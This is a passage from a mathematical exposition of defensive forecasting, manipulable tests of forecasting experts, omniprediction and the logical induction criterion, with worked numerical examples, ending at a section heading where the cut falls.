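K29's calibration bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, so it can't depend on knowing what comes next. A critic could therefore object that defensive forecasts only cancel old errors and aren't really predictions.

Perdomo and Recht, who defend the method, give two examples that support the objection. One is Ben's rule of using the last outcome as the next forecast, which brings the average forecast within $1/T$ of the average outcome. They add that no rule can guarantee an error below $1/(2T)$, because the last outcome arrives after the last forecast. Ben's rule can therefore be wrong every day and still be within a factor of two of the best possible by this measure.

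The other example concerns quantiles. Suppose that a forecaster names a temperature each day, that a forecast succeeds if the actual temperature is at or below it, and that the target is for 90 percent of forecasts to succeed. All temperatures are above −90 degrees and at most 60. The forecaster names 60 whenever the share of successes so far is at most 90 percent, and −90 whenever it is higher. A forecast of 60 always succeeds and a forecast of −90 always fails, so the forecaster names −90 on day 2 and every tenth day after that, and 60 on all other days. Without using any temperature readings, the forecaster keeps the share of successes after $T$ days within $0.9/T$ of the target.

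### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

Economists have studied the same problem from the tester's side. An expert, Bob, claims to know the probabilities that govern some process, and a tester, Alice, wants to find out whether he does. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, call a test manipulable if Bob can choose his forecasts at random in such a way that he is likely to pass on every possible sequence of outcomes. He needs to know the test but nothing about the process. Several broad classes of tests are manipulable:

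- Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection Is Manipulable*, considers checks that compare the average forecast with the observed frequency of events specified in advance. Even if Alice picks her checks at random, Bob can make the difference shrink to zero for almost all of them.
- Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, covers every test with a fixed number of rounds that an expert with the true probabilities is likely to pass.
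- Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests with no fixed end, provided that an expert who fails always does so after finitely many rounds.
- Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, covers tests that use the whole infinite record, provided that the test is a Borel function, a technical condition that ordinary tests satisfy.

In all these results, Alice's test must be fair to a truthful expert whatever the process is, and it can use only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob actually made.

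Sandroni's proof uses a minimax theorem, as Hart's does. If Bob knew how Nature was choosing the process, he could announce the resulting probabilities and pass as often as a truthful expert. By the theorem, he therefore has a single random strategy that does as well, or as nearly as well as he likes, against every process. For any sequence, some process produces it with certainty, so the strategy works on every sequence.

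Paying Bob according to the result of such a test doesn't help. Suppose Alice offers him a reward worth 1 for his forecasts, with a penalty worth 10 if they fail. If Bob can manipulate the test with a 5 percent chance of failing, his expected gain is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so he accepts the offer whether or not he knows anything.

### What it takes to catch him

Alice can do better if she asks for more than a record of forecasts. In Olszewski and Sandroni's test, Bob must announce his entire theory at the start, including what he would forecast after histories that never occur. Alice fixes a list of sequences $s^1, s^2, \dots$ such that every finite history is the beginning of one of them. For each $k$, she defines the neighbours of $s^i$ as the other sequences that match it up to some time, chosen late enough that Bob's theory gives them a total probability of at most $2^{-(k+i)}$. The neighbours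 of all the listed sequences together then have probability at most $2^{-k}$. Alice rejects the theory if the actual sequence is not on her list but, for every $k$, is a neighbour of some listed sequence. If the theory is true, she rejects it with probability zero.

If Bob draws his theory at random, some sequences are so close to the listed ones that Alice rejects almost every theory he might have drawn. These sequences form a large set in the topological sense, but they are not necessarily likely to occur. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that for any finite list of processes, Bob can still make rejection very unlikely under each of them.

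Alice can also succeed with forecasts and outcomes alone if she knows something about the process. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, give a simple case: independent tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. Alice passes Bob only if he always gives the same forecast and it equals the long-run frequency of 1s. A truthful expert passes, but an ignorant one would have to guess the bias exactly. Sandroni and Shmaya also construct a more complicated test for exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. This test needs both the restriction on the process and an infinite record. With any finite record, an ignorant Bob can manipulate every test that is fair to truthful experts.

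A better-informed rival also makes it harder for Bob to hide his ignorance. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. It rained on four of the five days when Anna said 0.8, so Anna passes this test and Carla, who always said 0.5, fails. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. It shows that the chance to acquire information can make a contract attractive to real experts while charlatans still refuse it.

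Olszewski and Sandroni note that Foster and Vohra's theorem is good news for a forecaster who aims to be calibrated. But they add that such forecasts may stay far from the true probabilities, and need only have the properties that the test checks.

### Treating the forecasts as true probabilities

The forecasts are only as good as the tests, so their usefulness depends on which tests we choose. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* calls good decisions "in a sense the ultimate justification of any forecasts", and we can write tests for the properties that forecasts need to support good decisions.

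Let $f(x,p,y)$ be some quantity that we can compute in each round, such as the loss of a person who acted on the forecast. We can compare its actual total with the total we would expect if each outcome were the toss of a coin with bias $p_n$. Write $\tilde y_n$ for the imaginary toss. Since an outcome is either 0 or 1,

$$f(x_n,p_n,y_n) - \mathbb{E}\,f(x_n,p_n,\tilde y_n) = \bigl[f(x_n,p_n,1) - f(x_n,p_n,0)\bigr](y_n - p_n).$$

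The right side is the gain of a bettor who buys $f(x_n,p_n,1) - f(x_n,p_n,0)$ tickets. If this stake is a weighted combination $v\cdot\Phi(x,p)$ of the features that Forecaster defends against, K29 guarantees that the actual and expected totals differ by at most $\|v\|c\sqrt{T}$. Perdomo and Recht call this property outcome indistinguishability, a term from a 2021 paper by Dwork and colleagues. It means that, for the chosen quantities, the outcomes look as if the forecasts had been their true probabilities.

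Ben's rule has this property for very few quantities. It defends only against the feature 1, which covers the number of rainy days but not the squared error, for which the stake is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1-2p$. If Ben's forecasts of 0 and 1 were true probabilities, his squared error would always be zero, but when rainy and dry days alternate, it is 1 every day. Adding $p$ to the features removes this discrepancy.

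### From forecasts to decisions

Suppose that a person chooses an action $a$ each day and suffers a loss $\ell(a,y)$. Let $\pi(p)$ be the action with the smallest expected loss if the chance of a 1 is $p$. Someone who trusts the forecasts takes the action $\pi(p_n)$. For any fixed action $a$,

$$\sum_n \ell(\pi(p_n),y_n) \approx \sum_n \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\pi(p_n),\tilde y_n) \le \sum_n \mathbb{E}\,\ell(a,\tilde y_n) \approx \sum_n \ell(a,y_n).$$

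The inequality holds because $\pi(p_n)$ is the best action when the chance is $p_n$. Both approximations are cases of outcome indistinguishability, and the stake $\ell(\pi(p),1) - \ell(\pi(p),0)$ and a constant are enough features to obtain them. If changing the outcome changes each action's loss by at most $B$, the person's regret (the total loss minus that of the best fixed action) is at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$.

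The loss can have almost any form, but $\ell(\pi(p),1) - \ell(\pi(p),0)$ must be continuous in $p$. This rules out some ordinary decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 0.3 in any weather and getting wet gives a loss of 1. The best policy is to carry the umbrella when the forecast is above 0.3. The stake is then 1 for forecasts below 0.3 and 0 above it, and Reality can exploit the jump as it did in Dawid's example.

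Vovk compares a person exactly at the cutoff to Buridan's ass, which cannot choose between equally good options. He proves that a continuous policy can come as close as we like to the best one if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss from a mixture of two decisions is never more than the average of their losses. A decision-maker can make the umbrella problem convex by choosing at random.

For example, suppose the probability of carrying the umbrella rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.29 to 0.31. The expected loss, calculated from the forecasts, is then at most 0.00125 a day more than under the sharp policy. Over 10,000 days, the bound on the regret is $283 + 12.5$, or about 0.03 a day. So, on average over the random choices, this person does nearly as well as someone who knew in advance whether always or never carrying an umbrella would lead to the smaller total loss.

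The same argument works against rivals that use side information, if Forecaster adds features for them. Perdomo and Recht use the features 1, $p$ and $x$, and compare the forecasts' squared loss with that of every linear function of the side information $x_n$. If the side information and the coefficients both have length at most 1, the regret is at most about $7.7\sqrt{T}$. The average regret per round is then at most about 0.077 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0077 after a million.

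Vovk extends the comparison to all continuous decision rules at once, for convex losses, but not to rules with jumps. In his counterexample, the predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Reality plays −1 when the prediction is positive or zero, and 1 when it is negative. Reality also encodes the signs of the past predictions in the number $x_n$. These numbers approach a limit, and $x_n$ is below that limit exactly when the next prediction will be positive or zero. A rule that predicts −1 when $x_n$ is below the limit and 1 otherwise is therefore always right, while the predictor is off by at least 1 in every round.

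### Competing with experts

The rivals can also be $N$ experts who announce forecasts before Forecaster does. For squared loss, Perdomo and Recht give Forecaster a strategy whose average loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{2T}.$$

With 100 experts, the total excess is never more than 2.3, however long the game lasts, so over 1,000 rounds the average excess is at most 0.0023 per round. With a million experts, the total is never more than 6.9.

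The strategy gives each expert an account that starts with 1. If expert $j$ forecasts $f_j$, each round multiplies the account by

$$\exp\bigl(2(p-y)^2 - 2(f_j-y)^2\bigr),$$

which is more than 1 when the expert did better than Forecaster. If the outcome really had probability $p$, no account would grow on average. Forecaster therefore looks for a $p$ at which the combined value of the accounts will be the same after either outcome. The common value can't exceed the present total. If there is no such $p$, a forecast of 0 or 1 keeps the total from growing. No account ever exceeds $N$, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

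Suppose two experts give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in the first round. Forecaster says about 0.67, and the total of the experts' accounts falls from 2 to 1.973 whether or not it rains. If it rains, the accounts change to 1.219 and 0.754, and Forecaster gives more weight to the expert who said 0.9 from then on.

The proof still works if the experts see $p$ before making their own forecasts, as long as those forecasts depend continuously on $p$. Vovk calls these second-guessing experts. One might always forecast $p + 0.05$ and another $p - 0.05$, both clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If Forecaster's average error were large in either direction, one of them would do much better than Forecaster. Expanding the squares shows that after 10,000 rounds against these two experts, the average error is at most 0.0254 in absolute value. An expert who makes such a correction only when $p$ is near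 a particular value, with the correction fading smoothly on both sides, similarly tests calibration near that value.

### One set of forecasts for many users

Users of a public forecast have different losses, which the forecaster can't know, and the best action for a farmer may be useless to an airline. Omniprediction requires a single set of forecasts that lets every user do nearly as well as the best rule in a given class by acting on $\pi(p_n)$ for their own loss.

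*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) builds on a condition called decision outcome indistinguishability. For each loss in the collection, the actual total loss of a user who trusts the forecasts must be close to the total the forecasts predict. This is the first approximation in the chain above, required for all the losses at once. The last approximation becomes a condition on the rival rules, known as multiaccuracy. Earlier work obtained decision outcome indistinguishability from full calibration, whose error Reality can force to grow faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The 2025 paper instead uses a condition called proper calibration.

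Forecaster can also combine goals by putting their features into one list or adding their kernels. Perdomo and Recht do this to get forecasts that are smoothly calibrated and have a Brier score close to that of the best linear rule.

### Prediction intervals

To get an interval that contains the outcome 90 percent of the time, a forecaster can forecast the outcome's 5 percent and 95 percent quantiles. To rule out the trick with the extreme temperatures, Perdomo and Recht check the share of successes separately in groups of rounds. The groups must depend on the forecast as well as on side information, because otherwise a forecaster could repeat the trick within each group. Among the days with forecasts below −50 degrees, for instance, the trick has a success rate of 0 percent instead of 90 percent.

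Success in these checks can change abruptly with the forecast, so Forecaster randomises between two very close values at which the past errors point in opposite directions. Reality sees the probabilities of the two values and then chooses a distribution for the outcome. The chance that the outcome falls in any interval must be at most $L$ times the interval's length, for some constant $L$ that Forecaster needn't know. Reality therefore can't make success much more likely at one of the two values than at the other, so the expected total error in each group grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

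### When the rivals are poor

All these bounds concern the rounds already played. Perdomo and Recht also derive a guarantee about new cases, but it requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution. Forecaster runs through $n$ examples, producing a slightly different forecasting rule at each step, then picks one of these rules at random for a new case. With 100 experts and 1,000 examples, the expected squared loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most 0.0023, the same figure as before.

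Regret is also misleading if decisions affect later outcomes. It compares a person's losses with the losses another action would have led to on the same outcomes, even though that action might have changed the outcomes. Vovk therefore describes the theory as one for "small" decision-makers, whose choices don't influence what happens next.

Even for a small decision-maker, low regret doesn't guarantee low loss. If the best of 100 experts has a Brier score of 0.25 over 1,000 days, the bound guarantees only that Forecaster's score is at most 0.2523, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 0.5 every day. Adding experts barely loosens the bound, since a million of them would raise the allowance from 0.0023 to only 0.0069. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them will predict well.

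## The logical induction criterion

In the forecasting game, the outcome is revealed at the end of every round, but a mathematical statement may stay open for decades even though the axioms already determine whether it is true. The laws of probability require every provable sentence to have probability 1, even before anyone has found a proof, as the example of the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ showed. Prices for such statements therefore need a different standard.

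### Dutch books and logical omniscience

The classical argument for obeying the laws of probability comes from betting. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued that anyone whose prices break these laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses for certain. One Dutch book is to sell one ticket on each outcome at prices that add up to less than 1, as in the example of sun, cloud and rain.

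Now suppose the digit is a 7 and a reasoner prices this claim at 0.1. A bettor who has computed the digit buys a ticket and gains 0.9. The gain is certain, since the digit could not have been anything else, so this too is a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out in 1990 that the bettor only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. To avoid every Dutch book, a reasoner would have to be logically omniscient, knowing everything that follows from the axioms.

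Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule in 1967. A reasoner must make $B$ at least as probable as $A$ only once someone has proved that $A$ implies $B$. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, so until someone runs a program, a reasoner could be certain that it will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead weaken the ban on Dutch books. They consider only betting strategies that a program can produce in polynomial time, and they forbid only unlimited winnings from limited risk. They have to allow finite winnings because for any true sentence there is a short program that buys it, and no reasoner can know in advance which such programs are right.

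### Markets, deductive processes and worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists $P_1, P_2, \dots$, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a rational price between 0 and 1. For example, a reasoner might price "this long row of ones adds up to an even number" at 0.5 on day 3 and, after counting the ones, at 1 on day 4.

A deductive process is a computable procedure that produces a finite list of sentences $D_n$ on each day $n$ and never removes a sentence once it is listed. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The reasoner aims to give sentences accurate prices before they appear on the list.

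A world assigns true or false to every sentence. On day $n$, the worlds not yet ruled out are those that make everything in $D_n$ true and obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, two unrelated sentences $\phi$ and $\psi$ can be true or false in four combinations, but only three remain once the process lists "$\phi$ or $\psi$".

Some of the remaining worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, a world in which the same digit of $\pi$ is both a 7 and an 8 remains until the process lists sentences that exclude it. Garrabrant and colleagues keep such worlds because a limited reasoner can't yet tell that they are impossible. A program can check whether a finite set of truth values obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but no program can check in general whether the set is consistent with arithmetic.

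### Traders and their orders

A trading strategy is a set of buy and sell orders for one day, together with the cash that changes hands. Suppose that $\phi$ costs 0.4 and $\psi$ costs 0.3. A trader who buys three shares of $\phi$ and sells two of $\psi$ pays 1.20 and receives 0.60. The result is the portfolio

$$-0.6 + 3\phi - 2\psi.$$

We value the portfolio in a world by replacing each sentence with 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. The portfolio is worth 2.4 if only $\phi$ is true and $-2.6$ if only $\psi$ is true.

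The size of an order can depend on prices up to and including that day's. It has to be a formula built from prices and fixed fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero. For example, a trader might buy

$$\max\bigl(0,\; P_6(\phi) - P_7(\psi)\bigr)$$

shares of $\psi$ on day 7. If $\phi$ cost 0.5 on day 6 and $\psi$ costs 0.2 on day 7, the trader buys 0.3 shares. As the price of $\psi$ rises towards 0.5, the order shrinks steadily to nothing.

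All such formulas are continuous, as Skeptic's stakes had to be in defensive forecasting. Because of this, there are always prices at which the day's orders can't profit, even when they are for sentences about the market's own prices.

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The trader is efficiently computable if some program, given $n$, writes the formulas that make up the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The program doesn't have to compute the market's prices, which may take much longer, because they are inserted into the formulas later.

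### Exploitation

By day $n$ a trader has accumulated some cash or debt and some shares. Let $T_i$ be the trades of day $i$ at that day's prices, and let $W(\cdot)$ be the value of a portfolio in the world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Bigl\{\, W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ not ruled out by } D_n \Bigr\}$$

is bounded below but not bounded above. The set contains every valuation of the trader's holdings, on every day, in every world that was still possible on that day.

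Suppose that a market prices $1+1=2$ at 0.5 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the process lists the sentence on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent 4.50, so its holdings are worth $-4.50$ in the remaining worlds where $1+1=2$ is false. The listing on day 10 rules out those worlds, and the trader's ten shares, which cost 5, are worth 10. From then on the profit after $n$ days is $n/2$. The values of the holdings never fall below $-4.50$ and rise without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

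The lower bound rules out traders who win by risking ever larger sums. A trader might buy 10 shares and resell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Every batch makes money, but before each resale the shares are worthless in some worlds, and the possible loss keeps growing. The lower bound is a looser version of the rule that Skeptic's capital can't go below zero, because a trader's losses only have to stay within some fixed limit.

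A trader can profit from sentences that the process never proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 0.2 and ten of $\psi$ at 0.3, for 5 altogether, and the process then lists "$\phi$ or $\psi$". At least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10, even if the process never proves either sentence.

Satisfying the upper side of the definition is much easier than getting rich, because the values only have to be unbounded in worlds that remain possible. Suppose the process never refutes $\phi$, but the price of $\phi$ sinks towards 0. A trader can buy one share for at most 1/2, another for at most 1/4, another for at most 1/8, and so on. The total cost never exceeds 1, and the number of shares grows without limit. There is always a remaining world in which $\phi$ is true, so this trader exploits the market even if no share ever pays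 out.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by giving an algorithm that sets each day's prices in response to the traders' orders.

### Arbitrage against a double negation

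Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate their notation with a trader who compares $\phi$ with its double negation, $\neg\neg\phi$ ("it is not the case that $\phi$ is false"). The two sentences have the same truth value in every world not yet ruled out, but a market might still price them differently. If $\neg\neg\phi$ costs $\delta$ more than $\phi$, the trader buys $\delta$ shares of $\phi$ and sells $\delta$ shares of $\neg\neg\phi$. If $\delta$ is negative, the trader instead sells $|\delta|$ shares of $\phi$ and buys $|\delta|$ shares of $\neg\neg\phi$.

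Here are five days of trading with invented prices:

| Day | Price of $\phi$ | Price of $\neg\neg\phi$ | Order for $\phi$ | Order for $\neg\neg\phi$ | Cash gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | buy 0.20 | sell 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | sell 0.10 | buy 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | buy 0.30 | sell 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | none | none | 0 | 0.14 |
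| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | buy 0.10 | sell 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

At the end the trader owns 0.5 shares of $\phi$ and owes 0.5 shares of $\neg\neg\phi$. If $\phi$ is true, the shares are worth 0.5 and the debt costs 0.5. If $\phi$ is false, both are worth nothing. The trader is 0.15 ahead in every world, and its strategy uses no information about whether $\phi$ is true or what $\phi$ is about.

This trader earns $\delta^2$ each day, so it exploits the market exactly when the squared gaps add up to infinity. If the gap stays at 0.1, the trader earns 0.01 a day forever. If the gap on day $n$ is $1/n$, the total profit never exceeds 1.65, so this trader doesn't exploit the market. But a trader who multiplies the order on day $n$ by $n$ earns $1/n$ that day, and these profits add up to infinity. Neither trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its gaps must shrink faster than $1/n$.

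### Why prices converge

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence approaches a limit. To see why, suppose that the price of $\phi$ falls below 0.4 infinitely often and rises above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6.

Garrabrant and colleagues' trader buys and sells gradually to make its orders continuous. In this example, it starts to buy when the price falls below 0.45 and owns a full share once the price is below 0.4. It starts to sell when the price rises above 0.55 and has sold everything once the price is above 0.6. It never owns more than one share, so its holdings are never worth less than $-0.45$ in any world. Every complete cycle gains at least 0.1, and there are infinitely many cycles, so the trader exploits the market.

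The trader needs the right thresholds but doesn't have to predict when the price will turn. If a price keeps swinging, some program in the class has such thresholds written into it, and the criterion covers every program in the class.

### Why the limiting prices are coherent

Let $P_\infty(\phi)$ be the limit of the prices of $\phi$. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that such numbers form a genuine probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms if they meet three conditions:

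1. Every provable sentence has probability 1.
2. Every refutable sentence has probability 0.
3. If the axioms prove that $\phi$ and $\psi$ can't both be true, the probability of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose a provable sentence had a limiting price of 0.9. From some day on, the sentence would follow from the process's list and its price would stay below 0.95. A trader who bought one share a day from then on would gain at least 0.05 per share in every remaining world. For a refutable sentence with a limiting price above 0, the trader would sell instead.

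For the third condition, suppose that $\phi$ and $\psi$ exclude each other and that the limiting prices are 0.3 for $\phi$, 0.4 for $\psi$ and 0.6 for "$\phi$ or $\psi$". Each day, a trader who sells one share of $\phi$ and one of $\psi$ and buys one share of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" takes in about 0.7 and pays about 0.6. The payoffs cancel in every remaining world, so the trader keeps about 0.1 a day. If "$\phi$ or $\psi$" instead costs more than $\phi$ and $\psi$ together, the trader reverses the orders.

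The prices therefore satisfy the laws of probability in the limit, including for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Abram Demski had already published a computable method with coherent limits in 2012, and they consider speed the main advantage of logical inductors. If a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1, however long its proof is.

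### What the criterion does not promise

All these results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so the prices could be nonsense for the first million days. K29, by contrast, has a bound on its error after every round.

No program can compute a general bound on the waiting time. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price stays above $1-\varepsilon$ if the sentence is provable. We could then find out whether $\phi$ is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of $\phi$ and one for a violation of the bound. If $\phi$ is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, by the same argument that shows the price of an unrefuted sentence stays away from 0, so the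 second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, which no program can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and say the algorithm is not meant for practical use. The algorithm has no way to concentrate on a question that someone wants answered. A logical inductor may also remain unsure of a true generalisation after seeing every instance of it confirmed. Any computable method whose prices are coherent in the limit has this last limitation.

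### Whether polynomial time is essential

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The 2016 paper used it for mathematical convenience. Allowing only traders whose programs run in time proportional to $n$ gives markets that are faster to compute but miss more patterns.

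Some restriction on traders is necessary, however. A computable price list can't separate all the theorems of arithmetic from all the refutable sentences, so every day some theorem costs at most 0.5 or some refutable sentence costs at least 0.5. A trader with unlimited computing time could find such a sentence, trade one share of it, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and start again. Each trade gains at least 0.5, so for every computable market there is a computable trader that can exploit it.

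A market that withstands a larger class of traders also withstands the polynomial-time ones, so logical inductors over the same process can differ greatly in how accurately they price sentences. Garrabrant uses this in a 2016 post, *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, to show that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. Market A defends against polynomial-time traders, and market B defends against traders with enough time to compute A's prices. For a certain sequence of sentences about A's prices, A's prices stay near 0.5, while B's approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The average is then near 0.75 for true sentences and near 0.25 for false ones, which reveals which sentences are true. A trader who could never evaluate the sentences can buy at 0.75 or sell at 0.25 and gain about 0.25 each time.

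### An objection from the limiting prices

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that prices that never change don't satisfy the criterion, even if they are the coherent limit that a logical inductor's prices approach as they improve.

The proof uses sentences such as "the first $m$ bits of the string are 0110...", about an infinite string that the process never reveals. For each length $m$ there are $2^m$ such sentences, exactly one of which is true, so coherent prices for them add up to 1 and the cheapest costs at most $2^{-m}$. Each day a trader sells its current shares and spends 1 on the next sentence in a list that covers every length. Since prices never change, it gets its money back with every sale and never has more than 1 at risk. For $m = 10$, it eventually buys at least 1,024 shares of some sentence. If that sentence is true, the shares are worth at least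 1,023 more than they cost. The possible gains grow without limit as $m$ increases, so the trader exploits the market.

The post concludes that the criterion may be too strong, since it seems to restrict how prices approach their limit instead of what the limit is. It suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation:

- Unbounded gains would count only if the worlds in which they occur have positive probability together. The trader above gets rich in a world that follows the cheapest bits forever, which may have probability zero.
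- The trader's value in some world would have to tend to infinity. In the example it is usually $-1$, with occasional high peaks.

A reply below the post argues that constant prices would still fail under the second proposal. A trader could look for sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ such that the combined claim "$\phi_1$ and ... and $\phi_n$" costs at most $2^{-n}$, and spend $2^{-n}$ on each combined claim. The trader then gets at least one share of each and spends at most 1 in total. If all the sentences are true, every share pays 1, so the total value of the shares tends to infinity. The reply only sketches the proof and doesn't show how to make the orders continuous.

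For arithmetic, the objection doesn't identify a usable method that the criterion wrongly rejects. Using the limiting prices from the first day would require already knowing everything the process will ever prove, and no program can compute them, because they would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. This defence fails for the unrevealed bits, because a price of $2^{-m}$ for every string of $m$ bits is coherent and easy to compute, and the criterion still rejects it. But if the process did start to reveal the bits, those constant prices would keep each bit at 0.5 even after it was revealed, so a method meant to work with any deductive process could not use them.

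## How a logical inductor computes its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm has three components. TradingFirm merges a growing collection of traders into one large trader. Budgeter limits how much each of those traders can lose. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the large trader gains almost nothing.

Each day's prices and orders depend on each other. To avoid circularity, TradingFirm first uses the earlier prices to express the day's orders as formulas, with that day's prices as unknowns. MarketMaker then solves for those prices.

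### MarketMaker

Suppose that the day's orders involve a finite set of sentences. Let $p_\phi$ be the price of sentence $\phi$, and let $s_\phi(p)$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that the trader buys when the list of prices is $p$. The number is negative if the trader sells. In a world $W$, the day's gain is

$$\sum_\phi s_\phi(p)\,\bigl(W(\phi) - p_\phi\bigr).$$

MarketMaker needs prices at which this sum is zero or negative in every world. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist by using a map that raises the price of whatever the trader buys, lowers the price of whatever the trader sells, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

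$$F(p)_\phi = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p_\phi + s_\phi(p))\bigr).$$

The map adds a number of shares to a price, which "Logical Induction" acknowledges is odd. Only the map's fixed points matter, though, and doubling all the orders would leave them unchanged.

With two sentences, the possible price lists form a square, and with $m$ sentences they form an $m$-dimensional cube. $F$ sends each point of the cube to another point of the cube. It is continuous because the orders are continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has at least one fixed point. (With a single sentence, $F$ is the map that gave the defensive forecast for an event with two outcomes.)

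At a fixed point, each sentence falls into one of the three cases from defensive forecasting: the trader doesn't trade it, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0. A buy order at a price below 1, or a sell order at a price above 0, would have moved the price. Therefore no term in the sum is positive, whichever sentences are true. This holds even in worlds that break the rules of logic, such as one in which $\phi$ and its negation are both true, so MarketMaker doesn't need the list of proven sentences.

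### A day with two sentences

Let $p$ be the price of $\phi$ and $q$ the price of its negation, $\neg\phi$. Suppose a trader buys $1 - p - q$ shares of each. If both prices are 0.4, the trader buys 0.2 shares of each at a total cost of 0.16. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares will be worth 0.20, and the trader gains 0.04 without knowing anything about $\phi$.

For this trader, the map is

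$$F(p, q) = \bigl(p + (1-p-q),\ q + (1-p-q)\bigr) = (1-q,\ 1-p).$$

Both results already lie between 0 and 1, so the cutoffs have no effect. A fixed point requires $p = 1-q$ and $q = 1-p$, which are the same equation, so the fixed points are exactly the pairs of prices with $p + q = 1$. At these prices the trader orders nothing.

This trader forces the prices to obey a law of probability but doesn't favor any particular probability for $\phi$, so prices of 0.9 and 0.1 would work as well as 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose we add a second trader, who buys $0.7 - p$ shares of $\phi$ and ignores $\neg\phi$. The only fixed point for their combined orders is $p = 0.7$, $q = 0.3$. The second trader's orders affect the price of $\neg\phi$ as well because the first trader links the two prices.

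A trader can contribute one small piece of knowledge, such as the fact that two prices should add up to 1, and profit whenever the market's prices violate it. It doesn't need to predict anything. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from methods that average the predictions of experts.

### Searching for rational prices

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a method for finding a fixed point. Applying $F$ repeatedly may never reach one. In the example with one trader, $F$ sends the prices (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6) and then back to (0.4, 0.4), so the prices alternate forever.

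An exact fixed point may also be irrational, but the market's prices must be rational. For example, if a trader buys $1 - 2p^2$ shares of $\phi$ at price $p$, the only fixed point is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.7071.

MarketMaker therefore uses an approximation. On day $n$ it goes through all the lists of rational prices one by one and stops at the first at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ in every world. The search always ends because the possible gains vary continuously with the prices, so every price list close enough to an exact fixed point meets this bound, and some of those lists are rational.

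On day 10 the allowed gain is 1/1024, a little less than 0.001. For the trader who buys $1-2p^2$ shares, a price of 0.707 is acceptable because the trader can gain at most 0.0001. A price of 0.71 is too high, since the trader sells 0.0082 shares and gains 0.0058 if $\phi$ is false.

To check a price list, MarketMaker only has to consider the sentences in the day's orders, which have finitely many combinations of truth values. It needs to try only one of these combinations. Contradictory worlds count too, so the trader's best world is the one in which every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false.

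The allowed gain on day 1 is 1/2, which is large enough that prices of 0.4 and 0.4 are acceptable for the trader who buys $1-p-q$ shares each of $\phi$ and $\neg\phi$. By day 10, the two prices must add up to 1 with an error of less than 0.001.

The daily allowances $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots$ never add up to more than 1. So if MarketMaker sets prices against the same trader every day, that trader's total gain stays below 1 in every world, and the trader doesn't exploit the market. This holds for any trader with continuous orders, even one whose orders take far longer than polynomial time to compute.

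### Why the traders need budgets

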